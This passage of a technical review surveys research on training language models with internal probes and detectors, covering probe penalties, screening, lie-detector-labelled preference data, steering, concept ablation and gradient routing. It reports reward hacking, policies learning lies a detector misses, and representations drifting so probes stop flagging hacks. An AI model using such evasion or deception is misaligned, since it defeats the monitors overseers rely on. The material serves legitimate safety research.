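The most worrying case is a run in which the policy never learned to hack. The researchers had lowered the probe's threshold to catch more hacks, and it initially flagged about 60% of rollouts, all of them wrongly. By step 400 it flagged almost none, and drift had reached −0.2. Someone watching the run would have seen false alarms disappear while the policy behaved well. But on a separate set of hacks, the share the probe caught had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the policy had discovered the loophole later, the probe would have missed about half of its hacks.

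### Does the penalty cause the drift?

Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a policy to shift its activations away from a probe. This is surprising because the standard policy-gradient update has no term that favours such a shift.

A researcher involved in Taufeeque and colleagues' work on deception probes suggested another explanation in a comment under the 2025 post: reinforcement learning leads the model to write hacks, and training on those hacks makes the model represent hacking as less deceptive. A deception probe's score would then fall because the representation it measures has changed, whether or not the reward includes a probe.

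The critic tested the idea on a fixed set of hacks, so changes in the text could not explain changes in the score. The layer-22 score fell by 0.17 after training without a probe and by 0.25 after training with the penalty. The critic then fine-tuned the original model on rollouts from the penalty runs, with no reward or probe, and the score fell by 0.27. It fell by 0.13 when the training data were instead concealed hacks that the original model had written on request. The models' answers to a short quiz changed in the same direction. The original model endorsed overriding an evaluation in 6 of 20 cases, the model trained without a probe in 10, and the model trained with the penalty in 14.

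The fine-tuning result is good evidence that learning to write certain texts can produce all of the drift, with no direct pressure on the activations. But the penalty may still increase drift just by influencing which hacks the model learns to write. The probe helped determine which hacks survived in the penalty runs, and training on those hacks caused twice as much drift as training on hacks from the original model. These were quick follow-up experiments, and the quiz is small.

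Two of Wong and colleagues' findings are harder for the critic to explain. In the run with the lowered threshold, drift occurred although there were no hacks for the model to learn from. And when the researchers dropped flagged rollouts instead of penalising them, there was no drift, even in runs where the model learned to hack. However, the hacks that got past the probe in those runs already had low scores, which left less room for a further fall. The concentration of drift around layer 22 is also inconclusive because, as the critic points out, the deception signal was already strongest there.

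A useful test would compute the same penalty from a frozen copy of the model. If the policy's activations drifted just as much, reading them during training could not be the cause. The answer would affect what developers should do, because if a model no longer represents hacking as deceptive, a new deception probe may also fail, while a probe for the hack itself might still work. Both sides agree that developers need to recheck their monitors after training.

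### How strong to make the penalty

Wong and colleagues varied the penalty's size, the probe's threshold and the way the score entered the reward. To compare these settings, they measured how large the penalty was relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps:

dominance = average of |penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|)

Greater dominance went with less hacking (r = −0.65). It also went with more drift, but that correlation was much weaker (r = −0.24).

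When the researchers halved the penalty to 1.5, the lower penalty did nothing to stop the hacking. The policy didn't need to evade the probe, because hacking earned more reward than an honest attempt despite the occasional penalty. By the earlier formula, hacking would earn 2.7 on average and an honest attempt 1.4. Doubling the original penalty of 3 to 6 reverses the order, with 0.4 for hacking and 1.0 for an honest attempt.

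But a strong penalty can also outweigh the reward for solving the problem. This was worst when the researchers made the penalty proportional to the probe's score, so nearly every rollout was penalized. With a maximum penalty of 6, 40% of these runs degenerated into returning only wrong answers. Drift averaged −0.62 in the runs that collapsed under a probe penalty.

A problem the policy can't solve illustrates the mechanism. An honest but failed attempt with a probe score of 0.4 earns a reward of 0.5 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.9, while a worthless program that compiles and has a probe score of 0.03 earns 0.5 − 0.03 × 6 = 0.32. Training makes the worthless program more common because it has the larger advantage. In the example the paper examines, almost all of the rollouts flagged before the collapse were false alarms. Degeneration was rare across the study, with 12 cases in 670 runs, two of them unrelated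 to monitors.

In the extreme case, the probe supplies the whole reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic puzzles. Their probe predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUC of 0.98, and using it to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. When they trained the model on the probe's score, accuracy fell by 22 or 25 points, depending on the starting model. Multiplying the score by the result of a real correctness check prevented this drop, because wrong answers could no longer earn a high reward. It did not significantly improve accuracy, however. The evidence is weak because this is a Stanford course project and the reward experiments used one small model, but the results agree with the larger study.

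### Dropping flagged rollouts

Developers can also exclude flagged rollouts from the policy-gradient update, which Wong and colleagues call screening. Only the remaining rollouts in the group count toward the average reward, but the KL penalty still applies to the flagged ones.

With the coding probe, screening eliminated representation drift but not hacking, because the policy could still learn hacks that the probe missed. With the judge, screening was no better than a penalty.

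When the researchers used perfect labels to screen out every true hack, four runs in ten still learned to hack. The labels marked a rollout as a hack only if it successfully overwrote the tests and failed to solve the problem. Rollouts that overwrote the tests and also solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so overwriting the tests still became more common. A penalty would have discouraged hacks, whereas screening only withholds the reward for them.

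Screening has another drawback when the monitor flags many rollouts. In one run in *Steering RL Training*, the probe removed more than half of the rollouts. Since correct answers were rare, the few remaining hacks had a large influence on the update, and the policy soon produced almost nothing but hacks. In the post's three-seed comparison, penalties prevented hacking better than screening did, but at the same monitor accuracy, screened policies solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems.

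### Medical advice and biographies

For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues first applied a simple penalty, then an improved design based on the coding results. They lowered the monitor's threshold to catch more hacks and replaced the hardest training prompts with easier ones. They also used the probe for screening instead of penalties and switched to a more capable model as the judge.

| Task | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design, change in hacking |
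|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biography | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of a policy trained without the flawed reward, even though the probe was a poor classifier, with an AUC of only 0.65. At its original threshold, it caught 18% of hacks. At the lower threshold, it caught 75% but also flagged 48% of acceptable answers. Dropping that many acceptable answers reduced performance by only 1.2 points, whereas penalising them would probably have done serious harm.

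The reward in this task also made the hack easier to discourage with a probe. Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis earned 0.5, half as much as a correct answer, whereas a hack in the coding task earned as much as a real solution. Part of the improvement also came from the easier prompts, which don't depend on a monitor.

The biography task was much harder for the probe. It caught 68% of hacks in the data used to set its threshold but only about 30% of those that appeared during training. With the improved probe design, only 11% of the policy's claims were accurate on average, the same as with no monitor. The improved judge removed what the researchers counted as hacking and raised accuracy to 32%. Accuracy was 23% before training and 49% for a policy trained without the extra weight on detail, so the judge recovered only some of the accuracy lost to the flawed reward.

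Differences in setup may explain why Prasad and colleagues succeeded against hallucinations. Their probes were trained on the task itself, applied to a frozen copy of the model, and used to reward corrections. The biography probe was trained on an unrelated dataset and had to counteract a reward that increased with every additional claim, true or false.

### When checking the output is enough

In the coding task, ordinary software can check whether a program overwrites the tests, so a developer doesn't need a probe for this. In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty based on true labels kept hacking near zero, and the policies trained with it solved more problems than those trained without the loophole. Wu and Tang acknowledge that removing a model's access to the tests is simpler than any intervention based on its activations.

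An independent researcher compared a probe with a simple output check on arithmetic problems. The reward had a deliberate flaw that let Qwen2.5-0.5B earn full marks by copying a wrong answer shown in the prompt, which it learned to do within about five training steps. The probe then separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998, but the output check, which compared each answer with the prompt, identified every case. The probe's AUC was 0.565, barely better than guessing, before the model had written anything, when a warning would have been most useful.

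The researcher then tried to produce a less obvious hack by requiring the model to show several steps of working. The model almost never combined plausible working with the copied answer, so training had no such hack to reinforce, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. These were single runs with a very small model, and a more capable one might find hacks that no simple check detects. A probe could be worth its risks in that case, but a developer would find it much harder to tell whether the model had stopped hacking or the probe had only stopped flagging it.

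## Choosing training data with internal detectors

Developers can run an internal detector before training to decide which examples a model learns from or which of two answers counts as better. The training algorithm then uses only ordinary text and labels, not activations. When a probe instead penalises rollouts during training, it scores new text at every step, so training can favour whatever the probe misses. Running the detector beforehand greatly reduces this risk, but the detector's mistakes become part of the training data.

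### From a verdict to a label

To study this, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of simulated conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one conversation, an assistant knows from an internal log that its company's app recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage has grown by 12%.

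The study assumes that ordinary labellers prefer a lie they don't notice, while more expensive reviewers recognise lies and reject them. The detector decides which answers go to the reviewers. Cundy and Gleave simulated both groups by giving an unnoticed lie a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1, and then applying the usual formula for preferences:

detector flags B: P(A preferred) = sigmoid(1 − (−1)) = 0.88

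detector misses B: P(A preferred) = sigmoid(1 − 2) = 0.27

A missed lie therefore becomes the preferred answer 73% of the time. By this formula, a caught lie is still preferred 12% of the time, although the paper reports 5%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains on the pair with the loss

−log sigmoid( β · [ log( π(y⁺) / πref(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / πref(y⁻) ) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and πref is a frozen copy. At the start the policy and the copy are identical, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Training lowers it by making y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻. If B is y⁺, the model learns to deny the incident, and the wrong label initially pushes as hard as the right one would have pushed the other way. It makes no difference whether the detector was nearly certain or only just on one side of its threshold, so calibration matters less than it does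 for a reward.

The detector reduces the number of reviews needed to catch lies. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. Cundy and Gleave estimate that 18,000 reviews would be enough to train a small detector and check every answer it flags, which would catch 80% of the lies. Reviewing 18,000 random answers instead would catch only 15%. With random reviews, the average reward for lying would be about 1.5, which is higher than the reward for telling the truth, compared with −0.4 when the detector chooses what to review.

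### Training against toxicity

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* tested both training on preferences labelled by a probe and training with a probe in the loss. The model, Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, responded to toxic online comments. Each probe was a logistic regression on layer 20 activations, averaged over the response. The researchers fitted each probe to 500 responses that a text classifier had labelled as toxic or non-toxic.

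In the preference experiment, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. The response the probe scored lowest became the preferred answer, and the one it scored highest became the rejected answer. The researchers then trained on 70% of these pairs with DPO. For the baseline, the text classifier chose the pairs instead. No gradient passes through a probe in either version.

The supervised experiment is the only part of the study that passes gradients through a probe. The researchers trained the model on the toxic comments and added the probe's score, multiplied by a weight, to the usual loss. They wanted a model to be able to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. The table gives the share of toxic responses to 100 new comments and the AUC of three kinds of probe on the trained model. Before training, 22–23% of responses were toxic. The retrained probes are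 new probes fitted to the trained model's activations.

| Training | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
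| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Training on preferences labelled by a probe clearly reduced toxicity. The baseline, which used labels from a text classifier, did better by three or four responses in 100, but the same classifier also graded the final responses, which favours the baseline.

More surprisingly, probes worked better after probe-labelled training than after training without a probe. The researchers suggest that DPO on the probe's labels encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads. This is doubtful, because the DPO loss depends only on the model's output probabilities in both cases, and the model never receives the probe's score. Noise is at least as likely an explanation, since each condition had only one run and few toxic responses remained after training to test the probes on. Noise would also explain an odd result in the baseline, where the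 retrained probes did worse than the held-out ones despite being fitted to the trained model.

In the supervised experiment, the probe reduced toxicity by only three responses in 100, and in further tests, weights of up to 1,000 did not consistently improve the result. The AUC of the single probe used in training fell from 0.97 to 0.94, and retraining restored it. The researchers think that training lowered the probe's scores but left their order mostly intact. A monitor with a fixed threshold would then miss more toxic text, so a developer may need to reset the threshold even when the AUC is still high.

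Retraining worked well enough that the researchers consider groups of probes largely unnecessary. But it requires new labels for the trained model's behaviour. A text classifier can supply these for toxicity, but a developer would need the expensive reviewers again to label deception.

### When a lie detector produced honest models

Cundy and Gleave's detector took the activations of the original Llama-3.1-8B as input. They fitted it to 5% of DolusChat, used it to screen the 58,500 conversations (90%) that served as preference data, and kept the last 5% for testing.

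They trained policies on these labels in two ways. The first was DPO, which is off-policy because it learns from existing answers, here one fixed pair per prompt. The second trained a reward model on the labels and then used GRPO, which is on-policy because it compares answers that the model itself writes, here eight per prompt. GPT-4o judged whether the final answers were deceptive and agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

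The table shows three of the resulting policies, each tested on 100 prompts. Sensitivity is the share of lies that the detector caught during labelling. The preference formula gives the values in the third column.

| Algorithm | Detector's sensitivity | Pairs in which the lie was preferred | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |

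The original model lied in 22% of its answers. DPO policies lied in fewer than 25% of theirs at realistic detector sensitivities, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. With GRPO, the rate jumped to over 85% once sensitivity fell below a threshold, which the paper gives as about 60%, 70% or 75% in different places.

The policy must have moved towards the particular lies that the detector had missed, because the labels didn't favour lies in general. They favoured the truth in 62% of pairs, and with a sensitivity of 57%, an average lie earns 2 − 3 × 0.57 = 0.29, much less than the truth. Nearly all of the lies that GRPO policies told did evade the detector used in labelling.

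Sensitivity matters partly because the reward model has to learn what missed lies have in common. At 95% sensitivity it has only about 2,900 examples of them, compared with 25,000 at 57%. When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact rewards, which made missed lies easier to tell from caught ones, policies turned deceptive below about 75% sensitivity instead of below about 60%. The more accurate reward model made the outcome worse because it reproduced the detector's errors more faithfully. The researchers expect larger models to need fewer examples to find such errors, although detectors also improved with model size. Their policies of one, three and eight billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

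On-policy training matters because GRPO samples many answers and reinforces those that score best, whereas DPO gets no scores for new answers and mostly learns how often lies are preferred overall. This helps protect against the model learning to evade the detector, but on-policy methods usually produce better models.

The KL penalty matters because the starting model mostly tells the truth. Suppose the reward model scores a certain kind of lie 0.5 higher than the truth, and the starting model tells such a lie once in a thousand answers. By the earlier formula for the best policy, the lie then appears in 13% of answers with β = 0.1 and in 96% with β = 0.05. Cundy and Gleave saw a similarly steep change when the detector caught about 68% of lies. With β below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies, while stronger penalties brought the rate towards zero. When the detector caught 91%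 of lies, the penalty made much less difference. With DPO, the penalty made no significant difference.

In these experiments a reviewer corrected the detector's false alarms, so the false alarms cost money but didn't affect the labels. In a cheaper version, anything the detector flagged got the low reward without a review, which would save about 48,600 reviews in a typical run. The preliminary results were similar for moderately sensitive detectors, but deception rose again at sensitivities above 90%, where false alarms became common. When truthful answers get a low reward, the reward model can learn what triggers the detector other than lying.

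The deceptive policies could still be detected. Many of the lies from the policy in the table's last row scored below the detector's threshold but well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

The study's main weakness is that the detector, the policies and the tests all used one synthetic dataset, in which a lie directly contradicts something in the prompt. A developer could not assume 90% sensitivity on other data. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open models. On unfamiliar cases, these detectors barely beat models that had only been prompted to spot lies. Probes may generalise differently from fine-tuned detectors. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), several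 members of the same research group still call the approach a promising defence.

### How often training consults the detector

In the toxicity study's preference experiment, a probe scored 50,000 responses once, before training. In the hallucination experiment described earlier, probes scored nearly 12 million follow-ups that the policy wrote during training. Labels made before training stay fixed while the policy changes, and a person can read the labelled pairs and correct them before they have any effect.

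The lie-detector study shows that consulting the detector only once is not enough to prevent the policy from adapting. In the GRPO runs, the detector judged each pair once, but the reward model trained on its labels then scored about 150,000 new answers. This reward model acted as a substitute for the detector and carried over its errors, so the policy could learn which lies the detector missed even though the detector was no longer in use. Adaptation therefore depends on whether the policy gets feedback on text it has just written.

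Other forms of selection fall in between. When flagged rollouts are dropped during reinforcement learning, the monitor is applied to new rollouts at every step, so the policy can adapt to it. A developer who runs DPO in rounds, collecting and labelling new answers each time, would also let the policy adapt between rounds.

Selection can favour only answers that are already in the data, so in the toxicity study the model could learn nothing better than the best of five attempts. Fixed data also don't protect against systematic errors. If a detector consistently misses one kind of lie, even DPO trains on many pairs in which that kind of lie is the preferred answer.

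### Finding out what the data would teach

The detectors described so far look for a property that developers chose in advance. In June 2026, Goodfire introduced predictive data debugging, a method for finding lessons in the training data that nobody had thought to look for. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method in full and apply it mainly to Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the open Olmo models. Ai2, which makes Olmo, says that because it published the whole training pipeline, Goodfire could change one component at a time and compare the result with the official models.

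The method runs both answers in each pair through a model before preference training and records which sparse autoencoder features are active. It groups features that tend to appear together, such as several related to refusing a request. For each pair and each group it then computes

u = (features active only in the preferred answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / (features in the group)

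If a group has five refusal features and three of them are active only in the rejected answer, u is −0.6. The method also sorts the pairs by subject, using the features found in either answer and ignoring which answer was preferred. Suppose u averages −0.4 among pairs about crime fiction and −0.1 among all other pairs. From the difference of −0.3, the method predicts that training will make the model less likely to refuse requests for crime fiction. Subtracting the average for other pairs matters because preferred answers may be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

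Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO and measuring how the features in its answers changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in those changes (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicts how answers to a particular kind of prompt will change, had an R² of 0.58. Many of its groups contained only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects were hard to measure.

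The 90% figure is impressive but narrow, because the researchers measured both the prediction and the outcome with the same kind of features, on prompts from the training data. It doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed in the way the features' names suggest. Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, promises predictions about reinforcement learning, but the tests used DPO. It also dismisses the obvious alternative of having a language model read the dataset, arguing that the model would have to guess what training will teach. A direct comparison of the two methods would be more convincing, especially as Goodfire is building its method into a product.

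Separate tests confirmed some of the predictions. The method found pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request presented as fiction and the rejected answer refused. After training on Dolci, models complied with harmful requests more often on standard safety tests. Training also made the model praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, a change that general tests of sycophancy missed. Another cluster consisted of fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills fish, which existing tests probably don't cover.

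Bhalla and colleagues found it harder to fix a problem than to find it. They tried removing the examples responsible, steering, and subtracting a concept's score from the reward implied by DPO. For harmful requests, subtracting the score worked most consistently across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Removing examples can stop a model from learning to comply with these requests, but it can't make the model refuse more often than it did before training.

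When the researchers used a linear probe to filter out one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds declined too, because the probe had learned to recognise heavy formatting in general. Filtering with sparse autoencoder features was more selective but reduced the targeted formatting less.

For four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including the physics flattery, the best method reduced the problem on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented web links. Even after the researchers removed the offending fan fiction from the preference data, training made the model more likely to write it. They found many more such stories in the data for the earlier supervised stage, and suggest that related examples in the preference data were enough to strengthen what the model had already learned.

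## Altering activations or gradients while a model learns

Filtering removes whole examples, including the parts worth learning. If a training answer solves a mathematics problem correctly but also flatters the user, a developer may want the model to learn the mathematics without the flattery. The developer can keep the example and alter the model's activations or gradients while it learns. No probe scores the answers, so training does not directly reward a lower probe score, but it can still change the representations that a probe would read.

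### Preventative steering

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy or malice. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to find one. A language model answers a set of questions under a prompt that asks for the trait, and again under a prompt that asks for its opposite. A second model filters out answers that don't fit. The researchers then run the model they want to train on both sets, average its activations over the response tokens, and subtract:

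v = average h (trait) − average h (opposite)

Each layer has its own v. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes choosing the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

Subtracting v while a model writes weakens the trait. Preventative steering instead adds v during fine-tuning:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. Developers stop adding the vector when training ends.

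Making a model flatter users in order to prevent flattery seems backwards, but a simple case shows why it can work. Suppose that fitting the data requires 5 units of flattery, that steering supplies 4, and that the weights supply w. The loss is

(w + 4 − 5)²

so training stops at w = 1 instead of w = 5. Once developers remove the vector, the model has only 1 unit of flattery. If the model already had 3 units before fine-tuning, the total with steering would be 7, which is more than the data require, so training would lower w from 3 to 1.

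Grant and colleagues observed both effects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and had GPT-4.1-mini rate how evil the trained model's answers were, from 0 to 100. The average score was about 92 without steering, 63 with α = 1, 33 with α = 2 and 3 with α = 9. They also further trained a model that had already learned to give such answers, using the same data. With α = 2, its score ended 61 points lower than without steering. Vectors of the same length that pointed in a random direction or towards sycophancy gave almost no protection, so merely disturbing the activations isn't enough.

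The steering vector represents malice, but it also stopped the model from learning something harmless that appeared in the same answers. When the researchers rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, an unsteered model learned to write 99% of its text in capitals. Training with α = 2 reduced this to 51%, and stronger steering blocked the habit.

Some of the protection also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Most of the remaining malice disappeared when the researchers tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training. The model had partly tied the trait to the training prompt, so testing it with a new prompt can make it look safer than it is.

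### Effects on refusals and general ability

Supporters of preventative steering recommend it because it preserves general ability. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether it also preserves refusals. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait to 89–100% on their scale. The table shows the trait level after training with the strongest steering they tried, α = 3. It also shows how often the model complied with HarmBench's harmful requests after training without steering and with it.

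| Training data | Model | Trait with steering | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

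General ability, measured by MMLU, changed by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength varied. But the hallucination vector affected refusals much more than it affected hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on hallucinated answers had reduced refusals, and that steering mostly counteracted this. The side effect was welcome here, but a developer who tested only general ability and the target trait would have missed it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes in the sycophancy rows may be noise.

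Mixing ordinary examples into the training data may be a simpler and more effective defence than preventative steering. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five defences against emergent misalignment, including preventative steering. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The best overall results came from mixing in ordinary examples selected by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them.

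### Flagging data with the same vectors

Persona vectors can also help developers find troublesome data before training. The simplest way is to run the model on each training answer, project its activations onto v, and flag the answers with the highest values. This finds answers that show the trait, but training on them may have little effect on a model that already shows it.

Grant and colleagues used a measure closer to what training will do. They computed the cosine between v and the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which is the direction in which training pushes them. A positive value means that the data push the model towards the trait. For the malicious answers, the cosine was 0.012, and it fell to −0.021 with α = 2, as expected from the flattery example when steering supplies more than the data require. The measure also correctly predicted that the malice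 vector would protect against sycophancy, but that the sycophancy vector would do little against malice.

However, this measurement would have missed one of the paper's datasets. The cosine for the sycophantic answers was −0.001, even though training on them raised the model's sycophancy score to 94. A developer could use the measurement to decide which data to inspect first, but a negative value does not show that a dataset is safe.

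### Removing a concept instead of supplying it

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach. During training it removes the part of each activation that lies along an unwanted direction:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Here v has length 1. If h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then v·h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Developers first need to find the directions to remove, for example by comparing average activations or picking sparse autoencoder features that appear to represent the concept. They can remove several directions at once, and they stop removing them after training.

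This suits spurious cues, which predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose a model must work out which person a sentence refers to, and in every training example the correct person happens to be a woman. The model could learn grammar or simply choose the woman. Let a be what it learns from gender and b what it learns from grammar, with the loss

(a + b − 5)²

Gradient descent starting from zero ends at a = b = 2.5. If developers remove the gender direction, a contributes nothing and b rises to 5, so the model learns only grammar.

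By the same arithmetic, removal gives a bad result if the data require the unwanted trait. Suppose a is malice along the known direction and b is malice along directions that nobody has identified. Removing a again makes b rise to 5, and the model becomes just as malicious. Steering that supplies 4 units leaves a total of 1 to learn, however the weights divide it between a and b. Removing a concept therefore works well when the model can easily learn an acceptable alternative, and supplying the concept is better when it can't.

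Direct comparisons loosely fit this pattern. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods in nine set-ups where the training data taught one wanted and one unwanted trait, such as speaking French and emergent misalignment. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one than either preventative steering or inoculation prompting. But the uncertainty was large, results varied greatly between set-ups, and the study's purpose was to introduce a competing method.

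Deleting the direction from the gradient, while leaving the activations alone, had even less effect. When Grant and colleagues did this at every layer while training on malicious answers, the model scored 89.6 for evil, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. Forcing the gradient's component along that direction to point away from malice reduced the score to 0.5, but the model's answers became incoherent if training continued beyond one pass through the data.

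Constraining the unwanted features can work for a while. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discouraged a model from strengthening a small, fixed set of features that controlled its misaligned behaviour. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data, with no loss of quality on the intended task. The misalignment returned when fine-tuning went on long enough, and the model seemed to have begun using other features or layers. Success in a short training run is therefore only weak evidence that a method that blocks a direction will keep working.

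### Goodfire's intentional design

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposed letting developers choose what a model learns from each example. Its example is a text in which a model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time.

To separate these lessons, Goodfire splits the gradient into sparse autoencoder features. For feature i, with direction dᵢ and activity fᵢ, it computes

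effect on feature i = average over tokens of fᵢ · (dᵢ · g)

where g is the gradient in the residual stream. Since the features have labels, a developer can read what the example would teach. The list for the pirate text includes mathematics and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A developer who wants only the mathematics could then discard the rest, or even reverse the pirate features so that the text teaches the model to stop talking like a pirate.

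According to the essay, projecting a feature's direction out of the gradient fails to discard the feature, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model finds another way to produce it. Goodfire's Tom McGrath draws from this the general principle of not fighting gradient descent. As The Cognitive Revolution summarises it, successful methods change the loss so that the model naturally tends to learn what developers want. Preventative steering fits the principle, because a model already steered to flatter users during training gains little by learning to flatter them.

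Most of this remains a plan. The essay shows the split for one example and says algorithms exist that can learn the mathematics without the pirate speech, but it doesn't describe them or give results. It also mentions, without details, changes to gradient flow that training had not yet worked around in Goodfire's experiments. The published evidence consists of the hallucination experiment, which used probe rewards instead of splitting gradients, and later tests of steering, filtering and reward changes by Bhalla and colleagues. In the longer term, Goodfire hopes that a language model with a written constitution will review every training example and decide what the model being trained should learn from it. Goodfire acknowledges that the meaning of a feature may drift during training and that current tools can affect only fairly simple behaviours.

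A commenter in the online discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* argues that choosing among gradient components would help only if developers could correctly interpret all of them. Otherwise, the pressure to learn the behaviour moves to the components they don't understand. This is a strong objection to deleting components, and the results on malicious answers support it. It applies less to steering, which reduces the total amount left to learn, although a vector rarely supplies everything the data require. With α = 2, the malice vector supplied more than enough along its own direction, yet the model still scored 33 for evil, so it must have learned part of the trait in some other form.

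### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced another method, which lets the model learn the unwanted behaviour in weights that developers can delete. The method multiplies each example's gradient by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, that controls which weights that example updates. A developer can add spare weights to a model, let unwanted examples update only those weights, and remove them after training.

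Gradient routing does not need a label for every unwanted example. Once the spare weights can produce a behaviour, they also help predict unlabelled examples of it, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In their experiments, which they summarise in the post *Gradient Routing*, the method did better than data filtering when labels were scarce. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for removing dangerous knowledge during pretraining, where labelling every harmful document correctly would be very expensive.

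Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to reward hacking. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new weights, called adapters, to a frozen model. The "retain" adapter is for wanted behaviour and the "forget" adapter for hacks. A monitor's flag determines which adapter learns from a rollout, but doesn't change the reward:

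| Rollout | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Learns | Learns |
| Flagged as a hack | Does not learn | Learns at double strength |
| From a separate task without loopholes | Learns | Switched off |

The separate task gives the retain adapter practice at working alone, as it must after training.

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles whose reward could be hacked in three ways, only one of which the monitor recognised. With a reward penalty, the model stopped using the recognised hack but used another in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, it used the recognised hack in up to 38% of its answers during training. Deleting the forget adapter reduced all hacking to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When both adapters learned from every rollout, deleting one left a hack rate of about 22%,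 so the near-zero rate depended on the routing. On the same task, preventative steering reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT.

One reason for the result may be that the model didn't need other hacks to earn reward. Suppose one of 16 answers uses an unrecognised hack and earns 1, while the others fail and earn 0. GRPO, which divides by the spread of the group's rewards, gives that answer an advantage of 3.9. If eight of the others use the recognised hack and also earn 1, that advantage falls to 1.8 under GRAFT's rules. The reward penalty has the opposite effect because it makes the recognised hack fail, leaving the unrecognised one as the only success.

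This cannot be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also removed unrecognised hacks in some small test tasks where the model kept using them throughout training. Absorption might account for that, but Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for it weak. They also deliberately chose monitors with simple blind spots and tasks in which penalties fail, so their results do not show how often GRAFT would be the better choice. If the policy starts hacking every time, it produces no honest answers to learn from. Because unflagged rollouts train both adapters, useful skills can also end up in the adapter that developers delete.

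The monitor in these experiments reads text, so the only internal part of the method is where the learning happens. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tries replacing most of the labels with internal directions, and concludes that this works, but not in realistic settings.

### Keeping the model's view of the task

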